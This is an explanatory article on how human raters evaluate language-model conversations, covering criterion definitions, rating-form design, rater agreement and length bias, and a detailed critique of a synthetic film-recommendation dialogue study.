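# How Human Raters Judge Language-Model Conversations: Consistency, Redundancy, Naturalness and Fluency

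## What raters are asked to judge, and how a quality becomes a question

In a human evaluation of a conversational language model, people called raters read the model's conversations, or talk with it themselves, and judge how good the conversations are against stated criteria. Each conversation is between an agent, which is the system that asks, answers or recommends, and a user. The user may be a real person or a simulated user, a program that plays the person's part so that developers can produce conversations in bulk. This program is now usually a second language model. Researchers use the ratings to decide which of two systems is better, and increasingly to check whether they can trust a language model to do the rating instead.

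A web page shows the rater all or part of a transcript, with a question and a few possible answers below it. The rater clicks an answer, and the researchers store it as a number or a word. Any later claim that one system is "more fluent" than another is based on many of these answers.

*Factors Influencing the Perceived Meaningfulness of System Responses in Conversational Recommendation* (Manzoor, Cai and Jannach, 2023) compared two systems that find out what a user likes through dialogue and then suggest items. Each screen showed the first part of a conversation about films between two people, ending with a message from the person looking for something to watch. Below it, the two systems' next replies appeared in random order. The rater scored each reply on a five-point scale from "Entirely meaningless" to "Perfectly meaningful". Raters earned $1.50 for ten screens, which took about nine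 minutes. One of the ten was an attention check with a prescribed answer, meant to catch people who clicked without reading. Of 107 recruits, nine failed the check and eight more gave inconsistent scores, such as different marks for two similar replies. The researchers discarded all ratings from those 17 people, leaving 810 for each system.

### Four faults in four turns

Suppose an agent opens by asking what kind of film the user would like. The user wants a comedy under two hours long and mentions never having seen a Wes Anderson film. The agent replies: "What kind of film would you like? You could try *The Wolf of Wall Street*. It is a film of which the enjoyment has been had by many." The user says this sounds too long and also rules out Wes Anderson: "I've already seen all of his."

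The user's two remarks about Wes Anderson contradict each other, which is a fault of consistency. A speaker is consistent when what they say does not conflict with some reference, such as their earlier turns, a persona or a goal. The agent asked the same question twice although it already had the answer, which is redundancy, or repetition that serves no purpose in the conversation. *The Wolf of Wall Street* runs for three hours, so the agent also failed at feedback-following, which means acting on what the user has said. The agent's last sentence is grammatical but hard to read, which is a fault of fluency. It is also a fault of naturalness, because an utterance is natural if people would plausibly produce it in that situation, and hardly anyone would say this when recommending a film.

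Even in this short exchange, the faults overlap. The repeated question is redundant, and it also shows that the agent did not use the user's answer, so a rater could fairly mark it down for either fault or both.

### From criterion to question

Criteria are the qualities that researchers want to know about, such as consistency and redundancy. Before raters can judge a criterion, the researchers have to choose the wording of a question, a set of answers, a stretch of conversation and some instructions. Together, these choices are the criterion's operationalisation. For redundancy, one team might ask "Does the agent ask for anything the user has already told it?" and accept yes or no. Another might ask "How repetitive is this conversation?" with answers from 1 to 5. Any careful reader of the invented exchange would answer yes to the first question, but might well answer 2 to the second, since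 one repeated question is a small annoyance. Both teams would publish a result for "redundancy", but the agent would look much worse in the first team's result.

It can be hard to tell which parts of a published study belong to the criterion and which to the operationalisation. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, suggest setting aside the experiment's design until one can say what counts as a better system in that evaluation. They try this on two older experiments, one in which eight people booked flights by talking to a system and another in which 200 people ran searches with one of two search algorithms. Both teams timed their users and considered a system better if it let people finish sooner, so Belz and colleagues count the two as evaluations of the same criterion.

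The film study combined several criteria in one scale. Its instructions told raters that a reply should be logical, complete and grammatically correct, and that a recommendation should match the user's stated preferences. A score of 2 could therefore mean an ungrammatical sentence, or a well-written one that recommended a horror film to someone who wanted a romance. Manzoor and colleagues wanted an overall verdict because earlier raters had mostly judged the language rather than the quality of the recommendations. One broad question is defensible for that purpose, but it gives a developer very little help in finding out what to fix.

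### The choices every study makes

Whoever writes the question has to decide which speaker the rater is judging. In the Wes Anderson exchange, the user contradicted themselves but the agent did not, so "Is this conversation consistent?" is a bad question. If the user is simulated, its developers will want to know about the contradiction, and a score for the whole conversation would not show which speaker was responsible.

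Raters may be asked to judge one message, which is a turn-level judgement, or the entire conversation, which is a dialogue-level judgement. A rater who saw only the agent's second message could spot the awkward sentence but none of the other faults, which all depend on earlier or later turns. Raters who judge the whole conversation have to combine good and bad turns into one answer and decide for themselves how much a single lapse should count. The film study took a middle course by having raters score one reply with the preceding conversation in view.

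Raters may also be either participants or third parties. Participants rate a conversation they have just had, so they know what they wanted and whether the suggestion appealed to them. Third-party raters have only the transcript. In the film study, they had to guess how well a film suited a stranger, though they could look up its plot and genre on IMDb. The advantage of third-party raters is that any number of them can rate the same transcript, while a conversation with one user has only one participant to rate it.

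The last big choice is the form of the answer. The rater can answer yes or no, pick a point on a Likert scale (an ordered set of answers, commonly 1 to 5), or say which of two conversations is better on the criterion (a pairwise comparison). *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent papers in which people evaluated longer machine-written texts, most commonly dialogue. Yes/no judgements appeared in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22%, and numerical scales without verbal labels in 21%.

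Many of the other choices seem to be made out of habit. Three raters is the most common number in those papers. The number of texts judged ranges from 10 to 23,040, with a median of 170, and no team used a power analysis, the standard statistical method for working out beforehand how many would be enough. Only about half of the papers include the raters' instructions, so readers of the other half have to guess what "coherence" meant to the people scoring it.

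### What agreement between raters means

Researchers measure inter-rater agreement by counting how often raters give the same answer about the same conversations, but some of those matches happen by chance. Two raters who each tick "fluent" at random for nine replies in ten, without reading any of them, will agree on about 82% of the replies. Researchers therefore usually correct for chance and report a score where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The corrected score can be much lower than the raw one. When Mei and colleagues tested their own helpers on the yes/no questions about each paper, the helpers matched the lead authors 81% of the time, but the corrected score was 0.51.

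Agreement may be low because the question is vague and each rater interprets it slightly differently. It may also be low because people differ about, say, how much repetition is tiresome, even when the question is clear. In that case the disagreement is a finding about people, and rewording the question won't remove it. The agreement figure alone isn't enough to tell which is the cause, and only 46% of the 284 papers report agreement at all.

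High agreement has its own trap. Raters can agree almost perfectly on whether sentences are grammatical while the paper presents the result as fluency.

### Why people do the rating

Human rating is slow and expensive compared with a computer program that scores thousands of replies in seconds. The best-known program of this kind is BLEU, introduced in 2002 for machine translation. It measures how many words and short phrases a system's output shares with a reference answer that a person wrote in advance.

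Word overlap with a reference can be a misleading measure of quality even in translation. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (Sai, Mohankumar and Khapra, 2020) describes a French sentence whose speaker loves grapefruit best while someone else prefers bananas. One candidate translation copies the reference except for a single word, which changes the most loved fruit to the most expensive one. Another correctly calls grapefruit the speaker's "favorite" but shares fewer words with the reference.

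The problem is far worse in conversation, because many different replies can be good. A request for a comedy of under two hours has hundreds of good answers, and the agent could also sensibly ask what the user found funny last time. If the reference reply names one film and the agent names a better one, the two replies share almost no words. The reference also can't show whether the agent is repeating itself, since that depends on the agent's own earlier turns. With recommenders and booking systems, evaluators can at least check whether users got what they came for. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, point out that open-ended chat has no such goal to check, which leaves human judgement as the obvious recourse.

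Researchers have known this for years but still use BLEU. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus et al., 2026) reviewed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found that BLEU was still the most frequent automatic measure in work on dialogue. Over the same years, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%. The share using model judges, which are language models that apply a criterion in place of a human rater, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. That shift makes the wording of criteria matter more, because model judges also need definitions and are checked against human ratings.

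### One name, many meanings

The qualities that raters judge are poorly defined. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, collected 165 papers with human evaluations from two decades of the main specialist conferences on text generation. The papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 different names. Using whatever definitions and questions they could find rather than the names, the team sorted the evaluations that seemed to measure the same thing into 71 groups.

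So about two thirds of the names were surplus. Researchers also used one name for several things, which is more worrying for anyone comparing results. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" 10, "coherence" 8 and "naturalness" 6. Some of the meanings of "fluency" were combinations, such as fluency together with grammaticality, because researchers often explain one quality to raters in terms of another. In fifty cases, the question to raters mentioned two or more criteria at once, so each rater had to decide how much weight to give each one.

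The count of 15 meanings of fluency is approximate. The papers gave no definition in 279 of the 478 evaluations and did not print the question in 311, so the team had to infer what the raters had judged. In the team's last agreement test, even the five annotators who agreed best with the rest scored only 0.25 on the choice of criterion, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Part of this disagreement comes from the vagueness in the papers that the annotators were documenting. Another team might have found 12 meanings, or 20, but is very unlikely to have found only one.

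Research on chatbots shows the same pattern. Liang and Li surveyed 105 chatbot papers from 2016 to 2020 and counted more than 27 criteria. Nearly half of the papers that reported "fluency" had measured grammaticality or naturalness. Half of those that reported "coherence" had measured relevance, consistency or whether the chatbot kept to the context. A reader who wants to know how consistent chatbots were in those years would therefore have to look under at least "consistency" and "coherence", and discard the results that measured something else.

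### A standard list, and where the criteria fall in it

One response has been *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they defined and operationalised each criterion. The form does not standardise what the criteria's names mean. The most thorough attempt to do that is *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025). It combines two newer surveys with the one from 2020, covering 933 evaluations in total, and derives from them a taxonomy of 114 criteria, each with a standard name and definition. The taxonomy describes what researchers already measure and does not prescribe what they should measure.

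The taxonomy first divides criteria by what the rater has to compare the output with. For some criteria, the rater needs only the output. For others, the rater also needs the input, since nobody can judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning of a sentence without seeing the sentence. For a third group, the rater needs a target, which is a reference answer of the kind that BLEU uses. For the fourth, the rater needs something outside the system, such as a person trying to get a task done or a situation in which someone might speak. The qualities in the invented exchange fall into three of these four groups.

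| Criterion | Nearest standard entry | What the rater compares | Fault in the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Fluency | Nothing beyond the text | The awkward last sentence |
| Redundancy | Nonredundancy | Parts of the text with each other | The question that came twice |
| Consistency | Internal Consistency of Outputs, or Consistency with Input | The text with itself, or with something the speaker had to go by | The two remarks about Wes Anderson |
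| Feedback-following | Relevance to Input | The agent's reply with the user's request | The three-hour film |
| Naturalness | Naturalness | The utterance with the situation and the people in it | The awkward sentence again |

None of them belongs with the targets, which is the argument against reference replies in another form.

Whether a quality is judged within the output or against the input depends on what counts as the output, which for Belz and colleagues can be a whole dialogue or a single reply. If an agent asks the same question twice, the repetition is a flaw within the output when the output is the whole dialogue. But if the output is only the agent's second message, the earlier turns are part of its input, and a rater can find the repetition only by looking back at them. Consistency varies in the same way. A contradiction between two turns is a flaw within the dialogue, while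 a simulated user that departs from the persona in its instructions conflicts with its input.

Feedback-following fits least well. Belz and colleagues' example for Relevance to Input asked raters of counselling conversations whether a reply was on topic and relevant to what had gone before. *The Wolf of Wall Street* would probably pass that test, since the user had asked for a comedy and many people find the film funny. But it exceeds the two-hour limit, and Consistency with Input is the better entry for that failure, so a researcher interested in ignored requests may need both entries.

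The standard definitions give raters little help. They define a better system in terms of fluency as one "that produces more fluent output". Belz and colleagues chose this wording on purpose, to keep words like "grammatical" from introducing a second criterion, but it doesn't explain fluency to a rater who is unsure what it means, and the researcher still has to write the instructions. The taxonomy works better for classifying criteria. Yang and colleagues used a language model to sort the criteria from their thousands of papers into it and had to add only six entries, plus a general one for overall quality.

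Naturalness shows why classifying these qualities is useful. In a 2018 experiment, raters scored the "naturalness" of sentences that three systems had generated from data by answering the question "Could the utterance have been produced by a native speaker?" Belz and colleagues classify this as Native Speaker Likeness, a quality of the output in itself, because the question doesn't mention a situation. They note that asking whether someone's bank account is overdrawn is flawless English but very odd in the middle of cooking instructions. When the name of a quality and the question don't match, they classify it by the question, because raters often never see the name.

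## A complete rating form: eight questions about movie-recommendation dialogues

Many studies publish scores for "consistency" or "naturalness" without the questions raters answered. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh (2025), in *Synthetic Dialogue Generation for Interactive Conversational Elicitation & Recommendation (ICER)*, published their full rating form along with sample conversations. They wanted to produce conversations at Google to train film recommenders. Existing collections often restrict users to set phrases about features such as price or location, and hiring people to write richer conversations is slow, expensive and error-prone. They therefore had a computer generate both sides of each conversation and asked human raters to judge the result.

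### How the dialogues were made

The data came from MovieLens, a public collection of 25 million film ratings by 162,000 people. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh trained a model on these ratings that represents each person and each film as a list of 128 numbers, or vector. Comparing a person's vector with a film's gives an estimate of how much that person would like the film. Each simulated user's taste is one of these vectors, hidden from the agent. The agent starts with only a rough estimate of the vector and has to learn more by asking questions.

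A simulator then plays out up to seven turns, each with one move by the agent and one reply from the user. The agent can ask which of two films the user prefers, ask whether the user wants something different from a particular film (more romantic, for example), or recommend two films. The simulator draws the user's reply from the hidden vector. When the agent recommends two films, the user may accept one or turn both down and ask for something less serious.

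At this stage the conversation is a record of moves. Templates turn each move into a stock English sentence, so every recommendation begins "These are 2 movies you might like". Gemini Ultra, a Google language model, then rewrites the conversation one message at a time. Its instructions were to keep the film titles and years, add short comments about the films, and have the user briefly explain each choice. For example, the template user's request for "something less artsy" than *Moonstruck* becomes "I prefer a more straightforward approach to storytelling." The model received the earlier messages but not the later ones, because when it had the whole conversation, it sometimes made a speaker react to something nobody had mentioned yet.

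The rewritten version of a template dialogue has different wording, but it contains the same films in the same order, and the user accepts and rejects the same recommendations. This makes the second half of the rater study more informative than it first appears.

### Eight criteria and their questions

Raters first read a short introduction, which explained that the agent was there to help the user find films and had no preferences of its own. It did not mention that the user was simulated. Raters then read the conversation, with numbered turns, and answered a yes/no question for each of eight criteria.

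| Criterion | What a "yes" meant | Speaker judged |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The conversation is getting somewhere, and the agent seems to understand the user's preferences better over time | Agent |
| Behavioural consistency | The user's choices and replies seem to come from one person | User |
| Non-redundancy | The agent does not keep asking similar questions or repeating recommendations | Agent |
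| Factuality | Everything either speaker says about films is accurate | Both |
| Context consistency | Neither speaker says anything out of context | Both |
| Attribute consistency | The agent follows the user's replies and tailors its recommendations to them | Agent |
| Naturalness | The conversation flows so naturally that the rater can imagine having one like it | Both |
| Fluency | Both speakers' language is fluent | Both |

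A rater who answered "no" then had to list the turns with problems, for example "3,4,5". An optional comment box followed, where the rater could explain the fault or suggest a better reply. Raters therefore judged the whole dialogue on every criterion, but judged individual turns only where they found something wrong.

The criteria's names are a poor guide to the questions. Three include the word "consistency" but concern different faults. One is about whether the user sounds like a single person, and another is about whether both speakers stay on topic. The third, "attribute consistency", is about whether the agent follows the user's feedback, since the attributes are the qualities of films that the user has asked for more or less of. Ratings on this criterion, and perhaps on "progress", show how well the agent responded to what the user said.

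The questions also differ in how strict they are. The factuality and context consistency questions both include the word "always", so one wrong remark in seven turns should be enough for a "no". The progress question is about a trend, so a conversation can still get a "yes" despite a bad turn or two. The non-redundancy question is about whether the conversation is free of "any redundancy", but its explanation only mentions an agent that "keeps" repeating itself. If the agent repeats one question once, a careful rater could defend either answer.

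The question about naturalness doesn't match the definition. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh define a natural conversation as smooth and engaging, with relevant replies, but their raters were asked whether they could imagine having a similar conversation themselves. The sample dialogue on the form opens with a choice between *Stalker* and *Persona*, two art films from the 1960s and 1970s. Someone who has never heard of either might well answer "no", even if the conversation runs smoothly.

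### Nearly every answer was yes

For the first part of the study, Ryu and Ghavamzadeh picked 600 simulated users at random and took one rewritten dialogue from each. Three raters judged every dialogue, giving 1,800 answers per criterion and 14,400 in total. The share of positive answers was 94.6% for the lowest-rated criterion and between 97.4% and 99.4% for the other seven, with margins of error between 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh conclude that the dialogues are "compelling examples" of conversations with a recommender.

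Most of the dialogues may well be decent. Language models rarely write broken sentences, and there is little reason to expect the simulator to repeat a recommendation. But scores this high show a ceiling effect, which means they lose information because nearly every dialogue gets the top mark. A much better generator could gain only a point or two on most of these criteria, and a gain that small would be hard to tell from chance.

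The bigger problem is that Ryu and Ghavamzadeh report no yes/no results for comparison from the template versions, conversations between real people, or conversations with deliberate faults. If raters would have said "yes" to 95% of the stiff template dialogues, 98% for the rewritten ones is only a small improvement. A few dozen dialogues with planted errors would have shown how often raters notice them.

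There are reasons to think they often wouldn't. In the form's own sample conversation, the user contradicts an earlier remark. In another published dialogue, the agent offers *A Few Good Men*, a military courtroom drama, as a dark comedy with "a strong comedic undercurrent". Only a rater who knows the film can catch this. Seven turns may bring up fourteen films, and the form does not suggest looking them up, whereas the raters in Manzoor and colleagues' film study could use IMDb. Many raters who answered "yes" on factuality probably meant that nothing had struck them as wrong.

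*Style Over Substance* (2023) found that raters can miss major errors. Crowd workers compared answers for accuracy, and the paper converted their choices into Elo scores, which rise with each win and fall with each loss. Short answers with several major factual errors scored 955, almost the same as the 963 for short correct answers. Expert raters were much better at spotting false statements, but both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. An answer rated highly for fluency can therefore still contain such mistakes.

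The form also makes "yes" the easier answer. All eight questions ask the rater to confirm something good, and only a "no" requires going back through the transcript to find the faulty turns. The sample form has no attention check.

This also limits the value of the follow-up questions. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh suggest that developers could use the turn-level labels to train other models. But the published percentages imply only about 290 "no" answers out of 14,400, and raters listed turns only for those. If a rater overlooked a bad turn, or noticed it but decided that the dialogue was good enough overall, the data don't record it.

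### Setting the rewritten version against the template

In the second part, raters compared two versions of the same conversation, one from the templates and one rewritten by Gemini Ultra, without being told which was which. For each criterion they answered "A", "B" or "About the same", and at the end they said which conversation they preferred overall. This part again had 600 pairs with three raters each, but this time they did not list faulty turns.

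| Criterion | Rewritten better | About the same | Template better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 84.1% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| Progress | 71.4% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| Behavioural consistency | 67.9% | 23.3% | 8.8% |
| Non-redundancy | 37.1% | 35.1% | 27.8% |
| Factuality | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| Context consistency | 61.1% | 31.9% | 7.0% |
| Attribute consistency | 72.7% | 17.8% | 9.5% |
| Naturalness | 62.1% | 23.1% | 14.8% |
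| Fluency | 44.0% | 42.1% | 13.9% |

The published margins of error are at most 2 percentage points. They are probably too narrow, because they are about what independent answers would give, and three people who read the same pair will tend to react to the same things. Even with wider margins, the main result would hold: raters clearly preferred the rewritten versions, and the size of the preference varied a great deal by criterion. The first part of the study could not show such differences because all eight scores fell within a five-point range at the top of the scale.

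The rewritten version leads by 47 points on naturalness and 30 on fluency, but by more than 60 on factuality, progress and attribute consistency. This is odd, because the rewriting was meant to make the language more natural, and those last three criteria mostly concern what the agent knows and recommends, which the rewriting did not change.

### The same recommendations in better words

The pair of conversations on the comparison form helps show what happened. In both, the user asks for something more mainstream than *Miracle on 34th Street*, and the agent recommends *Sneakers* and *Aliens*. The template agent just lists the two films, while the rewritten agent introduces them as "mainstream films" and adds a few words about each. The recommendations are equally tailored to the user's request, but only the rewritten agent points this out.

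A rater can reasonably prefer the second agent, because an explanation helps the user see why a film might suit them, and people like to feel that someone has listened. But both agents recommended the same films, and a developer who read "attribute consistency: 72.7% to 9.5%" would naturally think the rewritten agent chose better ones. The rewriting sometimes shifts what the user asks for, as when "less artsy" became a wish for straightforward storytelling, so the films may fit the request a little better or worse than before. Small shifts in both directions are unlikely to explain a 63-point lead.

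Because the simulated user's taste is known, there is another way to check progress. Ryu and Ghavamzadeh gave another language model, Gemini Pro, a rough profile of each user and had it guess which of two films the user would prefer, one from the top quarter of the user's predicted scores and one from the bottom quarter. With the profile alone, the model was right 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 57.4% after it read one turn of the dialogue and to 61.3% after seven.

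The conversations do reveal something about the user, but more than half of the gain comes from the first turn, and the rest comes slowly. Raters said "yes" to progress at least 94.6% of the time. The two results are compatible because the test depends on how much Gemini Pro can extract from a dialogue, while raters were asked whether the agent "seems" to understand more. Raters never see the hidden vector, so they can only judge how understanding the agent sounds. A model that opens its messages with "Based on your preferences" will sound understanding whether or not the next film is a good choice.

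On factuality, raters preferred the rewritten agent to the template agent by 73.1% to 7.7%, the widest gap for any single criterion. This is the strangest of the results. The template agent says almost nothing about films apart from their titles and years, so it has little chance to be wrong, while the rewritten agent describes nearly every film, and any of those descriptions could be false. If factuality means the absence of errors, the template agent should usually win or tie.

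A change of wording may be responsible. In the first part, raters judged whether the speakers always made accurate statements about films. In the second, they chose which conversation was better for making accurate statements about films, and a rater could reasonably pick the one that made more of them. Both tables use the name "factuality", but the first question is about avoiding errors, while the second may be partly about giving information.

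### Length and other cues

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh mention that the rewritten versions are usually longer, and raters often favour longer texts even when they are supposed to be judging something else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 language-model replies that nearly 1,400 people had rated in late 2023. Of the twelve features they measured, length had the strongest association with the ratings. People also tended to see longer replies as more "factual and informative", while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. The association is modest, and because the question combined two qualities, it may partly reflect longer replies containing more information. Still, it fits the lopsided factuality result well.

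*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with practising lawyers, who compared legal documents that a language model had written to different standards. The lawyers tended to prefer the better documents, which were also usually longer. When the researchers generated new versions of the weaker documents that were longer than the better ones, the preference for quality shrank. They estimate that about 66% of the original preference, beyond what chance would produce, was associated with length. Some of that association may be legitimate, because it takes more words to cover more exceptions. A short description of a film is also useful to someone who hasn't seen it, so the raters in the film study may have had good reasons to prefer longer messages. But that study's rewritten messages were longer, better phrased and full of explanations, so it cannot separate the effects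 of these changes. A third version that rephrased the templates without adding comments or reasons would have helped.

Hiding the labels probably did little to disguise the two versions. The template user rejects recommendations with the same "No. I don't like them" every time, so anyone who had rated a couple of pairs could tell which was which. The order of the conversations could also have affected the ratings. On the published form, conversation A is the template version and B the rewritten one, and Ryu and Ghavamzadeh do not say whether they varied this. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) describes a similar comparison of tutoring conversations, in which the researchers randomised which one appeared on the left. Without this precaution, a habit of favouring the second conversation would look like a preference for rewriting. Such a habit seems very unlikely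 to have produced the 84% on its own, but it could easily account for a few percentage points.

Raters may also have formed an overall preference and let it influence their other answers. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) gave raters some responses that a model had written to a different request. Such a response deserves a low mark for relevance, but raters also marked it down for fluency and factuality, which had no reason to be worse. A similar effect could have inflated the scores for factuality and progress in the film study. An overall preference can't explain all the answers, though, because 42.1% called the two versions about the same on fluency, while only 7.9% did so overall.

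### Where the text and the table disagree

Ryu and Ghavamzadeh write that raters significantly favoured the rewritten versions on six of the eight criteria. The exceptions are fluency, where they consider the two versions equally good because the templates are already "sensible", and non-redundancy, where they say the model sometimes added background information that raters found redundant.

The paper's own table contradicts this for fluency. Raters chose the rewritten version 44.0% of the time and the template 13.9%. The intended point may have been that the rewritten version did not win a majority, or that "about the same" was almost as common an answer. Both are true, but the versions were still not equal, since 76% of the answers that expressed a preference favoured the rewritten version.

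The rewritten version also leads on non-redundancy, by 37.1% to 27.8%. This gap of about 9 points is larger than the margin of error, which is about 6 points even on the pessimistic assumption that the three answers about each pair count as one. The background information therefore explains, at best, why the lead is so small. That explanation also goes beyond the question's definition of redundancy, which was asking similar questions or presenting identical recommendations. Both versions ask for the same information and recommend the same films, so a rater who followed the definition should nearly always have chosen "About the same", but it made up only 35.1% of answers.

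Some raters may have misread the redundancy question and chosen the more redundant conversation. They had to say which conversation was "better for the redundancy", and the next sentence explained what makes a conversation redundant. All the other criteria on the comparison form have positive names, so only this one was open to that misreading. "Which conversation is less repetitive?" would have been harder to misread.

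### Three raters, but no agreement figure

Three people judged every dialogue, but Ryu and Ghavamzadeh pooled the answers and did not report how far the raters agreed. In the first part of the study, this makes it impossible to tell what the few "no" answers mean. Suppose that 2% of the answers on some criterion were "no", which is 36 out of 1,800. All three raters might have rejected the same 12 dialogues, which would suggest 12 real faults. Or there might have been 36 dialogues that one rater rejected and the other two accepted. The table would show 98% either way. Raw agreement would be high in both cases because so many answers were "yes", but a figure corrected for chance, or a count of how many dialogues got one, two or three "no" answers, would have distinguished them.

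Agreement probably also varies between criteria. *On the Reliability of User-Centric Evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems* (2026) found moderate reliability for qualities such as accuracy and usefulness when researchers combined several raters' judgements, and much lower reliability for humanness and rapport. In the comparison of the two versions, the missing agreement figure matters most for non-redundancy, where answers split almost evenly between the three options. Raters may have agreed, pair by pair, that rewriting made some conversations more repetitive and others less so. Or they may have been guessing what the question meant, since random answers would have produced a fairly similar split.

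## Consistency: whether a speaker contradicts earlier turns, a persona or a goal

The question "Is this user consistent?" doesn't specify what the user should be consistent with. Ryu and colleagues asked raters to compare the simulated user's replies with one another. Other researchers compare the replies with a description of the person or with a task the user has to complete. Raters need to see different material for each comparison.

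| Consistent with | What the rater needs to see | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker's own earlier statements | Everything the speaker has said so far, and the questions they were answering | A user has never seen a Wes Anderson film, then has seen all of them |
| The other speaker's statements | Both sides of the conversation | A user turns down a film that the agent never offered |
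| An assigned persona | The persona | A user whose persona hates horror asks for a slasher film |
| A goal | The goal | A user who needs a film for a six-year-old's party asks for gangster films |
| A hidden preference | Something readable that stands in for it, such as a list of favourite films | A user whose favourites are all westerns turns down every western |
| The topic | The preceding turns | A user answers a question about comedies with a remark about the weather |

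A reply can be consistent with a speaker's earlier turns but not with the speaker's persona or goal. For example, if a simulated user keeps asking for horror films when its persona hates them, its replies are consistent with each other but contradict the persona.

### The sample conversation on the film form

The sample conversation on Ryu and colleagues' rating form has five turns. In the first, the user chooses *Persona* over *Stalker* for its enigmatic characters, and the agent recommends *Who Framed Roger Rabbit?* and *Pacific Rim*. The user asks for something less sentimental and calls the mix of animation and live action in *Who Framed Roger Rabbit?* "too whimsical for my taste". In turn 3, the user rejects *Rob Roy* and *Iron Man* and asks for something more grounded in reality, so the agent offers *Gravity* and *American Beauty*.

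The problem starts in turn 4, when the user asks for something more stylised than *Legends of the Fall* because they enjoy "the visual expressiveness of animation". The agent suggests *Tangled*, which is animated, and *O Brother, Where Art Thou?* In turn 5, the user rejects *Tangled* and says they prefer "a more detached and objective visual style".

A careful rater could flag turns 4 and 5. The user's enthusiasm for animation in turn 4 is hard to reconcile with the complaint in turn 2, as is the wish for something stylised with the request for realism one turn earlier. The user also refers to *Legends of the Fall* as if the agent had just suggested it, although nobody had mentioned it. In turn 5, the user switches from expressiveness to objectivity without explanation. Turn 2 is also odd, since whimsy is a strange reason to want less sentiment, but it doesn't contradict anything the user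 said earlier.

A lenient rater could still answer "yes" to the consistency question, because plenty of people love animated films but dislike seeing cartoon characters in live-action ones. Ryu and colleagues do not report how the raters judged this conversation. Even if a rater answered "no", the list of faulty turns would be ambiguous, because the form asks for turns "where issues might arise". A rater who thinks turns 2 and 4 conflict could list either or both.

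### The speaker's own earlier statements

People often make statements that are in tension with each other, but most of these are not contradictions. Raters could use tests like the following to identify actual contradictions.

| Relation between two statements | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "I've never seen one of his films", then "I've seen them all" | Could both be true of one person? If not, does anything explain the switch? |
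| Change of mind | "A comedy, please", then "Actually, after the day I've had, something sad" | Does the speaker acknowledge the switch, or has the agent said something that would cause it? |
| Refinement | "I like animation", then "but nothing for small children" | Does the second statement narrow the first and leave the rest of it standing? |
| Preference that depends on context | A thriller for tonight, a cartoon for Saturday with the children | Do the statements concern the same occasion, the same company and the same comparison? |

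Contradictions about facts are easier to judge than contradictions about tastes, because a person may well want something different after reading a film's description but can't go back to never having seen a film. For tastes, it helps to ask whether a single film could satisfy both requests. *Fantasia* might suit someone who enjoys expressive animation and dislikes the Roger Rabbit mixture, but it is much harder to think of a film that is both visually expressive and visually detached. By these tests, the user's remark about animation in turn 4 is barely consistent with what the user said earlier, and turn 5 is inconsistent.

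The film form makes some allowance for context by asking whether the replies seem to come from the same person "under similar contexts", but it gives no guidance on changes of mind. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) covered these in the scale they used for *AGENTHABIT*, a study of how AI agents go about everyday tasks. To check whether the simulated user who made requests and gave feedback was believable, three raters scored 74 of its messages from 1 to 5 for "role and self-consistency", seeing only the conversation up to each message. A message that clearly contradicted the user's role, goals or facts got 1. A message that changed an important goal, circumstance or constraint "without explanation" got 2, so a user with a good reason for changing their mind need not lose marks.

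The average score was 4.57, and chance-corrected agreement between raters was 0.62. Most messages scored well, but the spread of the scores shows that some ratings were 3 or lower. The messages came from 17 conversations and included opening requests, which have no earlier statements to contradict. Raters judged these requests on whether they were plausible and made sense on their own. If every conversation contributed its opening request, nearly a quarter of the messages were very unlikely to fail on self-consistency.

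### How researchers came to label contradictions

*AGENTHABIT*'s scale measures degrees of inconsistency, while an older line of work gives each pair of sentences a label. *Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (2018) took its labels from natural language inference, a task in which a program classifies how two sentences are related. The second may follow from the first (entailment), conflict with it (contradiction) or do neither (neutral). The sentences came from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations between crowd workers who each played a person described in a few lines. Each pair combines a line from the persona or an earlier utterance with something the speaker said later.

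Comparing statements in pairs makes the judgement manageable, but it misses contradictions that only appear across three or more statements. Suppose a user has two hours free, needs half an hour of that for dinner, and picks a film lasting an hour and fifty minutes to watch in that time. No two of these statements conflict, but the three can't all be true unless the user eats during the film.

The "contradiction" label also covers some pairs of statements that could both be true but are unlikely to come from the same person, as *Q²* (2021) points out. Someone could be both a surgeon and a pastry chef, but a reader who saw both claims in one chat would suspect a mistake. Raters need to know whether such cases count as contradictions, because otherwise those who apply strict logic will answer differently from those who judge by plausibility.

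*Will I Sound Like Me?* (2020) used these labels to test three persona-based chatbots. Each test item offered 31 possible replies: the one a person had really given, ten that followed from the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten neutral ones. The chatbots ranked the replies by the probability they assigned to each, and all three put a contradictory reply first much more often than the real one. A chatbot choosing at random would have shown the same pattern, because there were ten contradictory replies for every real one. A fairer measure of whether the chatbots detected contradictions is how often they ranked contradictory replies above the ten that followed from the persona.

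*I like fish, especially dolphins* (2020) moved from sentence pairs to whole dialogues. Its DECODE collection contains contradictory conversations, some between two people and some between a person and a chatbot. The best detector still split each dialogue into pairs of utterances and checked each pair separately. On unfamiliar kinds of dialogue, this worked better than checking the entire conversation at once. The detector's results also correlated with human judgements.

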